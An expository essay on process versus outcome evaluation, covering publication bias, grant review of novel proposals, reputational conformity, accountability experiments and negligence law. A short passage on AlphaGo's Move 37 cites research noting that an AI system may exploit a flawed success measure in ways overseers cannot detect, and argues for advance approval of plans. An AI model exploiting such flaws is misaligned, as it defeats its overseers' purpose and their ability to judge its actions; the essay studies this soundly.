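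The case for passing over unsurprising findings is also weaker when more research will follow, because a precise study that confirms current beliefs can keep a later fluke from misleading readers. In one of Frankel and Kasy's numerical examples, a journal should publish a study only if its value exceeds 0.1, and a second, noisy study will arrive before readers choose again. A perfectly precise study that confirms the prior belief is worth 0.125, so the journal should publish it, but one as uncertain as the prior belief is worth only 0.02. The benefit disappears when the later study will be either so precise that it corrects any mistake or so noisy that readers will ignore it.

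### What selection does to the published record

Choosing by result makes published estimates unreliable when readers take them at face value. Let *P(θ)* be the probability that the journal publishes a study when the true value is *θ*, and let *S* be the study's standard error. With normally distributed errors, the average published estimate differs from the truth by

S² · P′(θ) / P(θ)

where *P′(θ)* is the rate at which the probability of publication changes as the true value rises. Published estimates are therefore right on average only if this probability is the same whatever the truth is. Frankel and Kasy prove that this happens only when the journal ignores the estimate altogether. It may still prefer studies with smaller standard errors, because these are a feature of the design.

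Suppose the training programme loses $100 per trainee. Only 7% of studies will produce an estimate above the $200 cutoff, but those published will report an average gain of about $290. Their 95% confidence intervals will contain the true value only 63% of the time. Selecting on statistical significance can be worse. If a programme has no effect and the journal publishes only significant estimates, none of the published intervals will contain the true effect of zero.

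Readers who start with accurate prior beliefs and apply Bayes' rule can still interpret a published study correctly. For them, an estimate of $500 moves the expected benefit to $200 whether or not the journal has rejected other studies. But they must also draw the right conclusion when they see no study, since the journal may have rejected an unsurprising one. Few readers can do this, because it requires knowing how many studies researchers submit and how precise those studies are.

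The best rule also depends on the journal's purpose. Frankel and Kasy (2020) show in an online appendix that a journal should publish unsurprising findings rather than surprising ones if the goal is for its published estimates to be as close as possible to the truth. In the training example, an estimate of $500 is likely to be off by about $330, while an estimate of −$100 is likely to be off by about $140. Ignoring results is a compromise that is less useful for policy than publishing surprising findings and yields less accurate estimates than publishing unsurprising ones.

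Frankel, interviewed for the American Economic Association's article *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), described the main result as a warning to reformers. If journals could publish all data and readers could absorb it, usefulness and credibility would not conflict.

### When a finding casts doubt on the study

So far the editor has known exactly how precise each study is. In practice, a study may contain a coding error or rest on a false assumption, and its reported standard error won't reflect the problem. The finding can then be evidence about the design, much as an outcome can be evidence about the decision behind it. An extreme estimate suggests hidden noise, as Frankel and Kasy point out, so a large enough estimate may move beliefs less than a moderate one.

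Suppose 10% of training studies have a hidden flaw that raises their true standard error from $200 to $2,000.

| Estimate | Chance that the study is flawed | Expected benefit if readers trust the design | Expected benefit allowing for flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$100 | 1.5% | −$100 | −$100 |
| $500 | 12% | $200 | $163 |
| $700 | 44% | $300 | $127 |
| $1,500 | over 99.9% | $700 | −$84 |

An estimate of $1,500 is so far from what anyone expected that it is almost certainly the result of a flaw. The government should ignore it, and the journal has no reason to publish it as news about the programme.

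Registered Reports give up most of this evidence. Chambers and Tzavella tell reviewers to mention any flaw they missed at the first stage and notice at the second, but not to expect a rejection. The authors usually discuss the limitation in the paper instead. Exceptions are rare and require the editor, authors and reviewers all to agree that there was a severe error. At the three journals where Chambers handled Registered Reports, no paper had been rejected at the second stage.

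This strictness makes sense because reviewers who dislike a finding can nearly always find something wrong with the method, and letting them act on it would bring back selection by result. Registered Reports instead allow quality checks that authors and reviewers agree on in advance and that don't depend on the main hypothesis. For example, a drug trial might check that patients took the drug. If the check fails, the journal can reject the paper. These checks catch problems that reviewers thought of beforehand, but an absurd main result may be the only sign of a problem that nobody anticipated.

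### When researchers respond to the rule

Frankel and Kasy's main model takes the supply of studies as given. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2024) adds researchers who decide whether a study is worth doing and who may exaggerate its results.

Even if nobody exaggerates, a strict journal may discourage researchers from doing studies. Suppose that the prior belief has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that a study has a standard error of 1, and that publication costs 1. If the journal ignores researchers' incentives, it should publish only estimates at least 2 away from zero, which is about 16% of them. A researcher will accept a 16% chance of publication if the study costs 10% of what a publication is worth to them, but not if it costs 50%. To get the more expensive study done, the journal has to lower the cutoff to about 0.95, so that it publishes half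 of such studies. Some of the findings it then publishes are not worth readers' attention, but the researcher would not do the study under the stricter cutoff.

A cheaper, less accurate design can be the better choice. Jagadeesan and Viviano give the example of a clinical trial that builds its comparison group from old medical records instead of recruiting patients to take a placebo. If the placebo trial is expensive enough, the journal may do better to encourage the cheaper one, because it would then have to publish fewer dull results.

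The model's publication rule changes further when researchers can see their honest result and then inflate it, with a burden on them that grows with the amount. Suppose that the burden of inflating an estimate by 1 equals the benefit of publishing, and that research has no other drawbacks for them. With a cutoff of 2, everyone whose honest estimate falls between 1 and 2 will inflate it to 2. Accepting studies on their design alone would stop this, but Jagadeesan and Viviano show that it is not the best response, because the journal would publish too many findings that change nothing.

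Their best rule replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual change in the probability of publication. The journal always publishes estimates above a higher cutoff, which lies between 2 and 3 in this example. Suppose it is 2.4. Below that, the probability falls steadily to zero at 1.4. A researcher with an honest estimate of 1.9 has a 50% chance of publication. Inflating the estimate to 2.4 would make publication certain, but the burden of inflating it would exactly offset the benefit of the extra 50 percentage points.

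This is why the journal publishes some unsurprising results. An honest estimate of 1.9 isn't worth readers' attention for its own sake, but giving it a chance of publication removes the incentive to inflate it. The journal raises the upper cutoff to avoid publishing too many such results. It also tolerates some exaggeration by researchers whose honest estimates fall between 2 and 2.4, because those findings were worth publishing anyway and a slight exaggeration does little harm.

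An editor would struggle to apply this rule, which requires knowing how hard it is for researchers to exaggerate and running a lottery for borderline papers. But it does suggest that Registered Reports are most useful in fields where researchers can easily bend their analyses. The easier it is to exaggerate, the more gradually the chance of acceptance has to rise with the result, until it hardly depends on the result at all. Results-blind acceptance therefore comes closest to the best rule in those fields.

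Jagadeesan and Viviano also assume that readers take inflated results at face value, so exaggeration misleads them. But exaggeration can either increase or reduce the bias in the average published estimate. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguish fast p-hacking, such as repeating an experiment until it works, from slow p-hacking, which means making small changes to an analysis. Fast p-hacking always worsens the bias from selective publication. Slow p-hacking worsens it when journals select weakly, but reduces it when they select strongly. The likely reason is that researchers push results that narrowly miss the significance threshold just past it, and these modest estimates lower an average that much larger, lucky ones had inflated.

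Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the bias by as much as 54% in research on behavioural nudges and increased it by 27% in research on development aid. They call this evidence suggestive, and they don't recommend p-hacking, which also produces false positives.

### What carries over to judging decisions

The advice to reject unsurprising findings depends on journal space being scarce. If space were unlimited, Frankel and Kasy's editor would have no reason to reject anything. A panel judging a single decision has no space to ration, so this part of the argument gives it no reason to look at the outcome.

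The advice does apply to choosing which decisions to review. A hospital with time to discuss two cases a month will learn more from cases that might change its practice, and outcomes help identify those cases. But if staff discuss only the cases that ended badly, they may think a treatment fails more often than it does. The selection causes this distortion, so unlimited time to discuss those cases would not prevent it.

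Frankel and Kasy's editor also differs from a judge of decisions, because the editor looks at results to learn whether the training programme works. When the design is known to be sound, an estimate of $500 and one of −$100 reflect equally well on the researcher. So a university could consistently judge its scientists on their designs alone while journals chose papers by their findings. Readers of Registered Reports still see the findings, since the journal ignores them only when deciding what to accept.

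The argument about hidden flaws carries over fully because it concerns what a result reveals, not space. It also qualifies the earlier statistical model, in which a better outcome always raised the estimate of decision quality. For example, an investigator should trust an investment fund's methods less if it reports returns that no sound strategy could plausibly produce.

Both publication models, like the informativeness principle, assume that the decision-maker weighs results properly, which human reviewers often fail to do.

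The lesson about sharp cutoffs applies wherever people report their own results. A bonus for reaching a sales target gives staff just below it a strong reason to inflate their figures, and a bonus that rises gradually weakens that reason. Publishing dull findings to reward careful work is needed only when publication is the sole reward available, and most employers can pay for careful work directly. For research, Jagadeesan and Viviano suggest a registry of unsurprising results that would give researchers credit without taking up readers' attention. For the study that costs half of what a publication is worth, a registry entry would have to be worth about 40% as much as a journal article.

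## Why judges underrate plans they do not recognise

Reviewers of a Registered Report approve a study before anyone has carried it out, and research funders do the same with grant proposals, so both have only the plan to judge. Even a careful judge who is neither timid nor protective of their own ideas would mark down a sound plan of an unfamiliar kind. Such a plan is harder to read, so the judge learns less from it and rates it closer to average. People often complain that judges favour conventional plans out of timidity or to protect their own ideas, and some do.

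### Two equally good plans

In the earlier statistical model, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose two plans both have a true quality of 2, better than about 98% of plans, and a judge approves any plan whose estimated quality is above 1. The judge's reading of the first plan, which is of a familiar kind, has an error variance of 0.25. The second plan uses a method the judge has never seen, so the error variance is 3.

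The readings for each plan average 2. A judge who weighs the evidence correctly multiplies each reading by 1 / (1 + error variance), which is 0.8 for the familiar plan and 0.25 for the unfamiliar one. The judge therefore rates the familiar plan 1.6 on average and approves it, but rates the unfamiliar plan 0.5 on average and rejects it.

Now suppose the judge also sees an outcome of the unfamiliar plan, with a luck variance of 1. The average plan (0) gets a weight of 1, the reading gets 1/3 and the outcome gets 1, so the average estimate becomes

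(0 + 2/3 + 2) / (1 + 1/3 + 1) = 1.14

and the plan passes. Individual readings and outcomes vary around these averages, so approval is never certain.

| What the judge sees | Average estimate | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 1.6 | 93% |
| Unfamiliar plan | 0.5 | 12% |
| Unfamiliar plan and its outcome | 1.14 | 61% |

This judge is unbiased in the sense that unfamiliar plans rated 0.5 have an average quality of 0.5. Its caution also leads it to overrate bad unfamiliar plans, giving those with a quality of −2 a rating of −0.5 on average. It still rejects those plans, so only its underrating of good plans affects which plans are approved. If familiar and unfamiliar plans are equally good as groups, 16% of each deserve approval, but the judge approves 13% of the familiar plans and 2% of the unfamiliar ones.

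Adding more judges may not help. Twelve judges with independent errors could together assess the unfamiliar plan as precisely as one judge assesses the familiar one. But panels usually average their members' scores, and if each member has already adjusted for uncertainty, the average will stay near 0.5 however many members there are. To gain precision from the larger panel, they would need to pool their raw impressions and then adjust once for the uncertainty that remains.

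The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes evidence that unfamiliar ideas are harder to judge. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot found that ratings of films at the Sundance festival varied more when the films were unconventional. Ratings of business pitches from the television show *Shark Tank* also varied more for the 250 most novel pitches than for the 250 least novel. They think people have fewer shared reference points when judging something new.

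Johnson had encountered this problem as a soldier in Afghanistan, where he helped devise a tactic in which troops left their armoured vehicles to look for buried bombs. Some colleagues called it brilliant, while others, based on their experience in Iraq, doubted he would survive two weeks. The two researchers also found that people treat disagreement about an idea as a bad sign, which would further lower support for novel ideas.

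### Approval before the act and review after it

A judge may not know a plan's outcome because someone has hidden it or because it doesn't exist yet. If a judge in a blind review underrates a plan that someone has already carried out, revealing the outcome can correct the mistake, as it does in the example. But if a judge must approve a plan in advance and rejects it, usually no one carries it out, so there is no outcome to reveal later.

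Judges hear about the plans they approved that failed, but not about the plans they refused that would have succeeded. A judge who tries to learn from known mistakes may therefore become more and more cautious.

Research on grant review has the same gap. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, points out that most studies of whether review scores predict success cover only funded projects. In one partial exception, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used economic stimulus money to fund 165 grants that its usual cutoff would have excluded. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cutoff. This doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, and the comparison doesn't separate unfamiliar proposals from ordinary ones that just missed the cutoff.

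Advance approval can also work against a plan that judges fully understand. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Among scientists, 70% are almost certain there is none and 30% are almost certain there is. The result is worth 1 to anyone whose mind it changes and 0 to everyone else.

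A scientist who believes in Martian life expects an experiment testing for it to change 70% of her colleagues' minds, so she values it at 0.7. If she is right, reviewers who see the finished work will value it at 0.7 too. Before the experiment, though, reviewers have to predict the result from their own beliefs. Each expects to be proved right, so they all value the experiment at zero if they consider only how much they themselves will learn. If they instead consider how much the whole field will learn, their valuations average 0.42.

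None of these reviewers is irrational or hostile to new ideas, but the scientist may be wrong, and she has no result to persuade them with. Gross and Bergstrom expect Registered Reports to favour cautious experiments for the same reason, although they don't conclude that journals should abandon the format.

### Novelty in grant review

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a US medical school to test how experts treat novel proposals. The competition had 150 proposals on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers from the school rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores.

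To measure novelty, a librarian assigned standard subject keywords to each proposal, and the researchers calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. They then compared novelty with scores, using the 689 scores for which they had detailed information about the applicants. After they adjusted for the applicant's record and features of the proposal such as its length, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, a difference of about one standard deviation. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, and at low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised scores.

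Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, and they take this as evidence that evaluators were not merely reading novel proposals with more error. That inference holds if evaluators report their raw impressions. But if they adjust for uncertainty, as the judge in the example does, more error hardly increases disagreement. The standard deviation of different judges' ratings would be 0.43 for the unfamiliar plan and 0.40 for the familiar one.

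The lower average score is harder to reconcile with the example. Adjusting for uncertainty lowers the ratings of good plans and raises those of bad ones, so if novel proposals were as good as the rest, they should have scored about the same on average. Either they were worse, or evaluators expected them to be worse, misjudged them or disliked them. Boudreau and colleagues favour misjudgment as the explanation, because experts may interpret a new idea using knowledge that doesn't fit it, but they concede that novel proposals may have had lower expected value.

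Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose research was furthest away, perhaps because they could see more of its flaws. So experts favouring work like their own doesn't fully explain the penalty for novelty.

Other studies also suggest that grant reviewers are cautious. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites one study that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council and another that found lower ratings for novel scientists in a Swiss programme. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave experienced reviewers invented comments on proposals and found that the risks described in them predicted scores better than the strengths did. Negative opinions may also spread more easily than positive ones within a panel. In two grant competitions, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021),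 in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, showed evaluators scores supposedly given by other evaluators, and low scores influenced them more than high ones.

But in *Choose Your Moments*, a choice experiment, biomedical researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed more. Novelty also differs from risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied grant renewal across 103,164 periods of funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work and how extreme the results were. The riskiest tenth of grants won renewal 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. More novel grants, however, won renewal more often.

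Journals offer the clearest contrast, because their reviewers can see the results. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It treated papers as novel if they cited unusual combinations of journals. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of papers was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others.

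We would expect this if seeing results eases judges' doubts about unfamiliar work, and Teplitskiy and colleagues consider Gross and Bergstrom's model a compelling explanation. But the comparison is indirect. Funders may have rejected the weakest novel ideas before they could become papers, and the journal data left out many rejected submissions. The journal study also measured novelty differently from the medical school experiment. An experiment that randomly showed or hid the results of the same studies would be a better test.

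### Move 37

The standard example of a good plan that experts would have rejected comes from the board game Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled top players and looked like a blunder, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recount in *MONA*. After the game, experts came to see it as brilliant.

AlphaGo's move 37 shows that even the best human judges can underrate an excellent choice. An expert with the power to veto the program's moves would probably have blocked it. The program would then have played something else, and the expert would have had no reason to suspect that the veto was a mistake.

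People remember AlphaGo's Move 37 because it worked, and strange moves that lose games rarely become famous, so the example doesn't show that choices which baffle experts are usually good. If experts would veto 100 of a program's moves, of which 95 are blunders and five are brilliant, someone who hears about only one of the brilliant moves won't learn that the veto would also prevent 95 blunders. Judging whether the veto does more harm than good requires knowing how many moves of each kind there are and how much each gains or loses.

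AlphaGo's victory in that game is also weak evidence that the move was good, because a strong player can win despite a blunder. Commentators who know who won may be too generous to the winner's moves. Playing on from the same position many times, with and without the move, would provide much better evidence. This is easy in Go but impossible for most decisions in medicine or business.

Farquhar and colleagues add that Move 37 was good because the goal in Go is perfectly specified. AlphaGo had learned from an exact measure of winning, so its strange moves tended to serve its designers' purpose. When the measure of success is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or may exploit the flaw, and human overseers may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore limit some future AI systems to plans that an overseer approves in advance, accepting that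 this could rule out some excellent ones.

### How much of the discount is justified

Defenders of cautious judges can reply that most unfamiliar plans are worse than familiar ones. Familiar methods have usually survived some testing, while many others are unfamiliar because people tried something similar and gave it up. If so, a judge should expect less of an unfamiliar plan before reading it.

If the average quality of unfamiliar plans is −1 instead of 0, the estimate for the good unfamiliar plan falls from 0.5 to −0.25. A typical good outcome raises it only to 0.71, which is still too low for the judge to approve the plan. Refusing this plan is a mistake, but a judge who ignored the lower average would approve too many bad plans.

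If judges mark an unfamiliar plan down just because they dislike novelty, neither uncertainty about the plan nor a lower average outcome for such plans can justify that extra deduction. Swift's *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* mentions a 2011 study at Cornell University in which people who said they wanted creative ideas still associated them with words such as "poison". That might be a sign of this dislike, but it doesn't show that they would refuse a sound plan.

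A better test compares the outcomes of familiar and unfamiliar plans that received the same rating. If judges are right to rate unfamiliar plans lower, the two groups should turn out equally well on average. If judges simply dislike novelty, the unfamiliar plans should turn out better, because they had to be better to earn the same rating.

Comparing all approved plans instead can be misleading. In the original example, both groups of plans are equally good and the judge is fair, yet approved familiar plans have an average quality of 1.45 and approved unfamiliar plans 1.19. This gap arises because the judge applies the same threshold to both groups but recognises exceptional plans more easily when they are familiar. Someone looking only at the averages might wrongly conclude that the judge had been too generous to unfamiliar plans.

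Azoulay and Greenblatt offer some evidence that the NIH penalises risk too heavily. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to publications that patents cited more often. The penalty also appeared steeper in more novel areas of research. But patent citations capture only part of the value of research, and they accept that a higher bar for risky projects may be partly justified.

How judges respond to results can also help distinguish uncertainty about a plan from dislike of it. In the original example, a typical outcome raises the estimate for the good unfamiliar plan by 0.64 but for the familiar one by only 0.07, because the judge was already fairly sure about that one. If a judge says that an unfamiliar plan is too uncertain to approve but hardly changes their mind after a good result, uncertainty is probably not their real objection.

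### Trial runs and reserved funds

A trial run can produce a result without committing the judge to the whole plan. Suppose the judge has rated two plans 0.5, one familiar and one unfamiliar, and could run a trial of either with a luck variance of 1. By the judge's estimate, a trial has a 19% chance of lifting the unfamiliar plan's rating above the threshold and a 0.3% chance for the familiar one. If the unfamiliar plan's true quality is 2, its chance is 63%. Judges should therefore use their trial budget on plans they are unsure about, even when familiar plans have the same rating.

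The trial has to resemble the full plan closely enough to be informative. A study may fail because it was short and cheap, and some plans, such as building a bridge, can't be tried in part. A judge may also reasonably refuse a trial that could cause severe harm.

From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its staff make small, short-term grants for exploratory research without peer review. The Good Science Project, which writes about science funding, warns that staff might not use such powers even when official policy grants them. People who believe that science requires peer review may be reluctant to bypass it.

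Funders can also reserve money for proposals that ordinary review would reject. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. The hope is that a single enthusiastic reviewer may have seen merit that the average score hides.

Wang tested this idea with 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. Unlike refused grant proposals, many rejected papers appear elsewhere, so their later citations can be counted. Wang compared ways of choosing which of these papers to accept if the conference had taken 10% more. Papers with the next-best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

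This counts against assuming that a lone enthusiast is usually right, but it doesn't test golden tickets directly, because the reviewers were scoring finished papers and had no ticket to use. A reviewer who can rescue only one proposal may choose more carefully. Citations may also undervalue unfamiliar work, and Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers.

A funder could still award part of its reserved money by lottery, even if funding the proposals with the next-best scores would produce better projects. Funding a random sample of refused proposals would show how refused proposals generally turn out. With a large enough sample, the funder could check whether unfamiliar proposals do better than familiar ones with the same score, and so whether its reviewers score unfamiliar proposals too low.

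## Why people judged on their plans choose conventional ones

Judges find unfamiliar plans hard to assess, so anyone who needs their approval has a reason to propose a familiar one. Even if judges could assess every plan perfectly, people who care about their reputation might still choose something because it makes them look competent, despite having private evidence against it.

### A manager who bets against his own evidence

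In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) models an expert working for an employer. The world is in one of two states, and the expert receives a private, imperfect signal about which. He then picks one of two actions, and it succeeds if it matches the state. Better experts receive more accurate signals, but neither the expert nor the employer knows how good this expert is. The expert cares only about how likely the employer thinks he is to be good.

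Prat's abstract numerical example could describe a fund manager who bets on company mergers. Half of all mergers go through, and half of all managers are good. A good manager's signal is always right when a merger will go through, but only half the time when it will collapse. A bad manager's signal is right half the time in both cases. The investor who employs the manager doesn't follow mergers.

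Suppose the manager bets as his signal suggests, and the investor sees both the bet and the result. The investor should then put these probabilities on the manager being good:

| | Merger goes through | Merger collapses |
|---|---|---|
| He bet that it would go through | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He bet that it would collapse | 0 | 1/2 |

A manager who bets on the merger always looks at least as good as one who bets against it, and he looks much better if the merger goes through, because only a bad manager would have failed to foresee that. A manager whose signal points to a collapse should think a collapse has a two-in-three chance. If he bets on a collapse, the investor will on average put the chance that he is good at 1/3. If he bets on the merger, the average is 5/9. So he bets on the merger, although he thinks it will probably fail.

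The investor can work this out too. Once every manager bets on every merger, the bets reveal nothing about ability and succeed only half the time.

If the investor sees only whether the bet made money, a profit raises the probability that the manager is good to 3/5 and a loss lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for a loss, but the example's assumptions imply 1/3.) The manager can now improve his reputation only by being right, so he follows his signal and wins 5/8 of his bets. The investor gets better bets and learns something about the manager.

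This result doesn't contradict the informativeness principle, because Prat's investor can't commit in advance to a pay formula based on results. It also requires ability to show more clearly in one choice than in the other. For the example, Prat's general condition for an honest bet can be written as

D_c / D_s ≥ [p / (1 − p)] × (F / H)

Here *D_c* is how much better good managers are than bad ones at recognising collapses, and *D_s* is their advantage at recognising mergers that go through. *p* is the share of mergers that go through. *H* is how often an average manager's signal points to success when the merger will go through, and *F* is how often it does so when the merger will collapse. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2/3, so managers conform. They would bet honestly if good managers recognised at least 75% of collapses.

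Prat also assumes that the manager doesn't know his own ability. In an earlier version of the paper without this assumption, the pressure to conform was weaker but the main results held. For conformity to last, investors must also think no better of a lone dissenter than of everyone else, because otherwise managers would have a reason to dissent.

### When the judge never sees the result

Prat also considers an employer who sees the manager's choice but not its result, as in outcome-blind evaluation. This can happen because the effects of a decision such as a health reform can take years to appear. He finds that an employer who is more likely to see the consequences can watch the manager's actions more closely with less risk of encouraging conformity, because only the fear of visible failure deters the manager from conforming.

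Suppose good managers recognise 90% of collapses, so that Prat's condition holds. If the investor sees both the bet and the result, managers follow their signals and win 72.5% of their bets. If the investor sees only the bet, a manager who bets on the merger appears 52% likely to be good, and one who bets against it appears 47% likely. When the result is hidden, this small difference is enough to make every manager bet on every merger, and they win half the time.

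The example is harsher than a well-run blind review, though. Prat's investor sees only the bet and uses it to judge the manager's ability, while a blind panel also sees the reasoning and is supposed to judge the decision. A manager who can document signs of an impending collapse should get full credit for betting on one, even if good managers see such signs less often than bad ones do. In a blind review, the pressure to conform comes from knowledge that people can't put in the file, such as a surgeon's bedside impression of a patient, and from panels that start judging the person instead of the decision.

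Prat offers suggestive evidence from finance. A 1992 study found that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Professionals monitor pension funds closely and talk to their managers about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways, and conformity to the monitors' wishes was only one of several hypotheses in the study.

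Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that seeing the consequences of a decision can also hurt the employer when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a growth has a 20% chance of being malignant, and that missing a cancer does 10 units of harm while an unnecessary biopsy does 1. Leaving the growth alone does 2 units of harm on average, and a biopsy does 0.8. A doctor who wants a reputation for being right would still leave it alone, since that is correct 80% of the time.

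Being watched can also make people stick to their first judgment instead of following the group. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models a committee whose members vote for the option their pooled information favours when votes are secret. When outsiders can see both the discussion and the votes, each member sticks to their own original signal. Less able members do so even if they have come to think it wrong, because looking consistent protects their reputations.

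### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have studied the same problem by telling people either that they will have to justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or that they will answer only for whether it was right (outcome accountability).

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, interviewed by Government Executive (2017), said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. One reason is that people simply adopt the views of whoever will judge them. He said accountability works better when people respect their audience, don't know its views and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Judges who keep their preferences private therefore make conformity harder, though people can often guess which plan a panel will find respectable.

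*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several cues. Process accountability consistently helped in simpler tasks, where each cue can be weighed separately, but the advantage did not extend to complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. These results questioned the view, previously held by many researchers, that process accountability is better than outcome accountability. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) later reported a null result.

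You can't tell from accuracy alone whether people follow rules too closely or not closely enough. If a rule predicts correctly 70% of the time, someone who overrides it at random in 30% of cases will be right only 58% of the time, so they would do better to always follow it. But if conditions change and the rule is right only 40% of the time, following it is worse than doing the opposite.

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had participants learn to predict outcomes from several imperfect cues. Process accountability encouraged people to follow the prescribed rules too closely, and outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far. In two further studies, self-focused group norms reduced the excess conformity under process accountability, and other-focused norms reduced the excess deviation under outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues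 conclude that which kind of accountability works better depends on these norms, on how good the rules are and on how much of the outcome is luck.

### Forecasters judged on process, outcome or both

In the largest of these experiments, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Some worked alone and others in teams. From August 2014 to June 2015, the volunteers could estimate the probability of up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date, and revise their forecasts as news came in.

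Everyone received the same training in forecasting methods. The outcome group was then judged only on accuracy, and the process group only on how well they applied good methods. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written reasoning without seeing the probability attached to it. The hybrid group was judged equally on process and accuracy.

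Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to the correct answer of a yes-or-no question scores 0.125. For each question, the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average.

| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Readers who revised their forecast after seeing the group's reasoning |
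|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The process group scored about the same as someone who always gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 59% probability. For the outcome group, the equivalent probability was about 63%. The gap was modest, but it widened during the season. Among individual forecasters it was smaller, at 0.018 points, and it disappeared on a second measure of accuracy.

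The process group explained its reasoning better, persuading more readers to revise a forecast. Across all groups, 85% of revisions were improvements, but those prompted by the process group's reasoning improved forecasts no more, on average, than those prompted by the other groups' reasoning. The hybrid group was nearly as persuasive as the process group, and its individual members were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

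Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability kept people to standard practice, while the outcome group was free to experiment. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the outcome group also got better feedback, which could account for some of the gap. It received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how each question had ended but got a detailed breakdown of its accuracy only after the season. In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate, so the methods themselves were not the problem.

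Another group had no accountability and did much worse, scoring 0.411. Its members were recruited separately and had no training, so the comparison is weak, although training made no clear difference to the averaged forecasts elsewhere in the study.

Forecasting also suits outcome accountability unusually well, because it offers many questions with clear answers within months. A surgeon or a head of state gets far fewer clear results to learn from. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2018), a later doctoral thesis, argues that the effects of accountability depend on such circumstances, including how random the environment is.

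### Custom as a legal standard

Courts hearing negligence cases have long had to decide, after someone has been harmed, whether the defendant took reasonable care beforehand. Rachlinski argued in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998) that the law reflects an understanding of hindsight bias. In *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (2000), he pointed out that no known technique reliably removes the bias from a judge's assessment. Courts therefore work around it by keeping some information from the jury, such as safety measures the defendant introduced after the accident, or by applying a standard that existed before the accident.

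Custom is one such standard, because a jury that knows about an injury can still establish what most doctors were doing at the time. *Statistics, Not Experts* (2001) explains that in most negligence cases custom is only evidence. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Medical malpractice is the exception in many jurisdictions, where a doctor who followed prevailing custom isn't liable.

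The rule protects careful doctors from being judged in hindsight, but only if they do what other doctors do. Daniel Merenstein could not easily rely on it because he had followed national guidelines on prostate screening rather than common practice.

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that custom in effect taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy existing methods. They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of accident victims. Her method permanently injures 2% of patients, and the customary method, at the same cost, injures 5%. If each method were used on 1,000 patients, doctors might have to pay for this many injuries:

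| Legal rule | Customary method (50 injuries) | Jane's method (20 injuries) |
|---|---|---|
| Following custom is a full defence, and departing from it is negligent | 0 | 20 |
| Doctors pay for every injury | 50 | 20 |
| The court correctly compares costs and benefits | up to 50 | 0 |

Jane's method prevents 30 injuries, but under the custom rule it exposes the doctors who use it to 20 lawsuits. A rule based only on results would favour her method because it harms fewer people. Custom is a test of the plan, but the court applies it only after someone has been hurt, so the 30 patients who avoided injury never testify for her.

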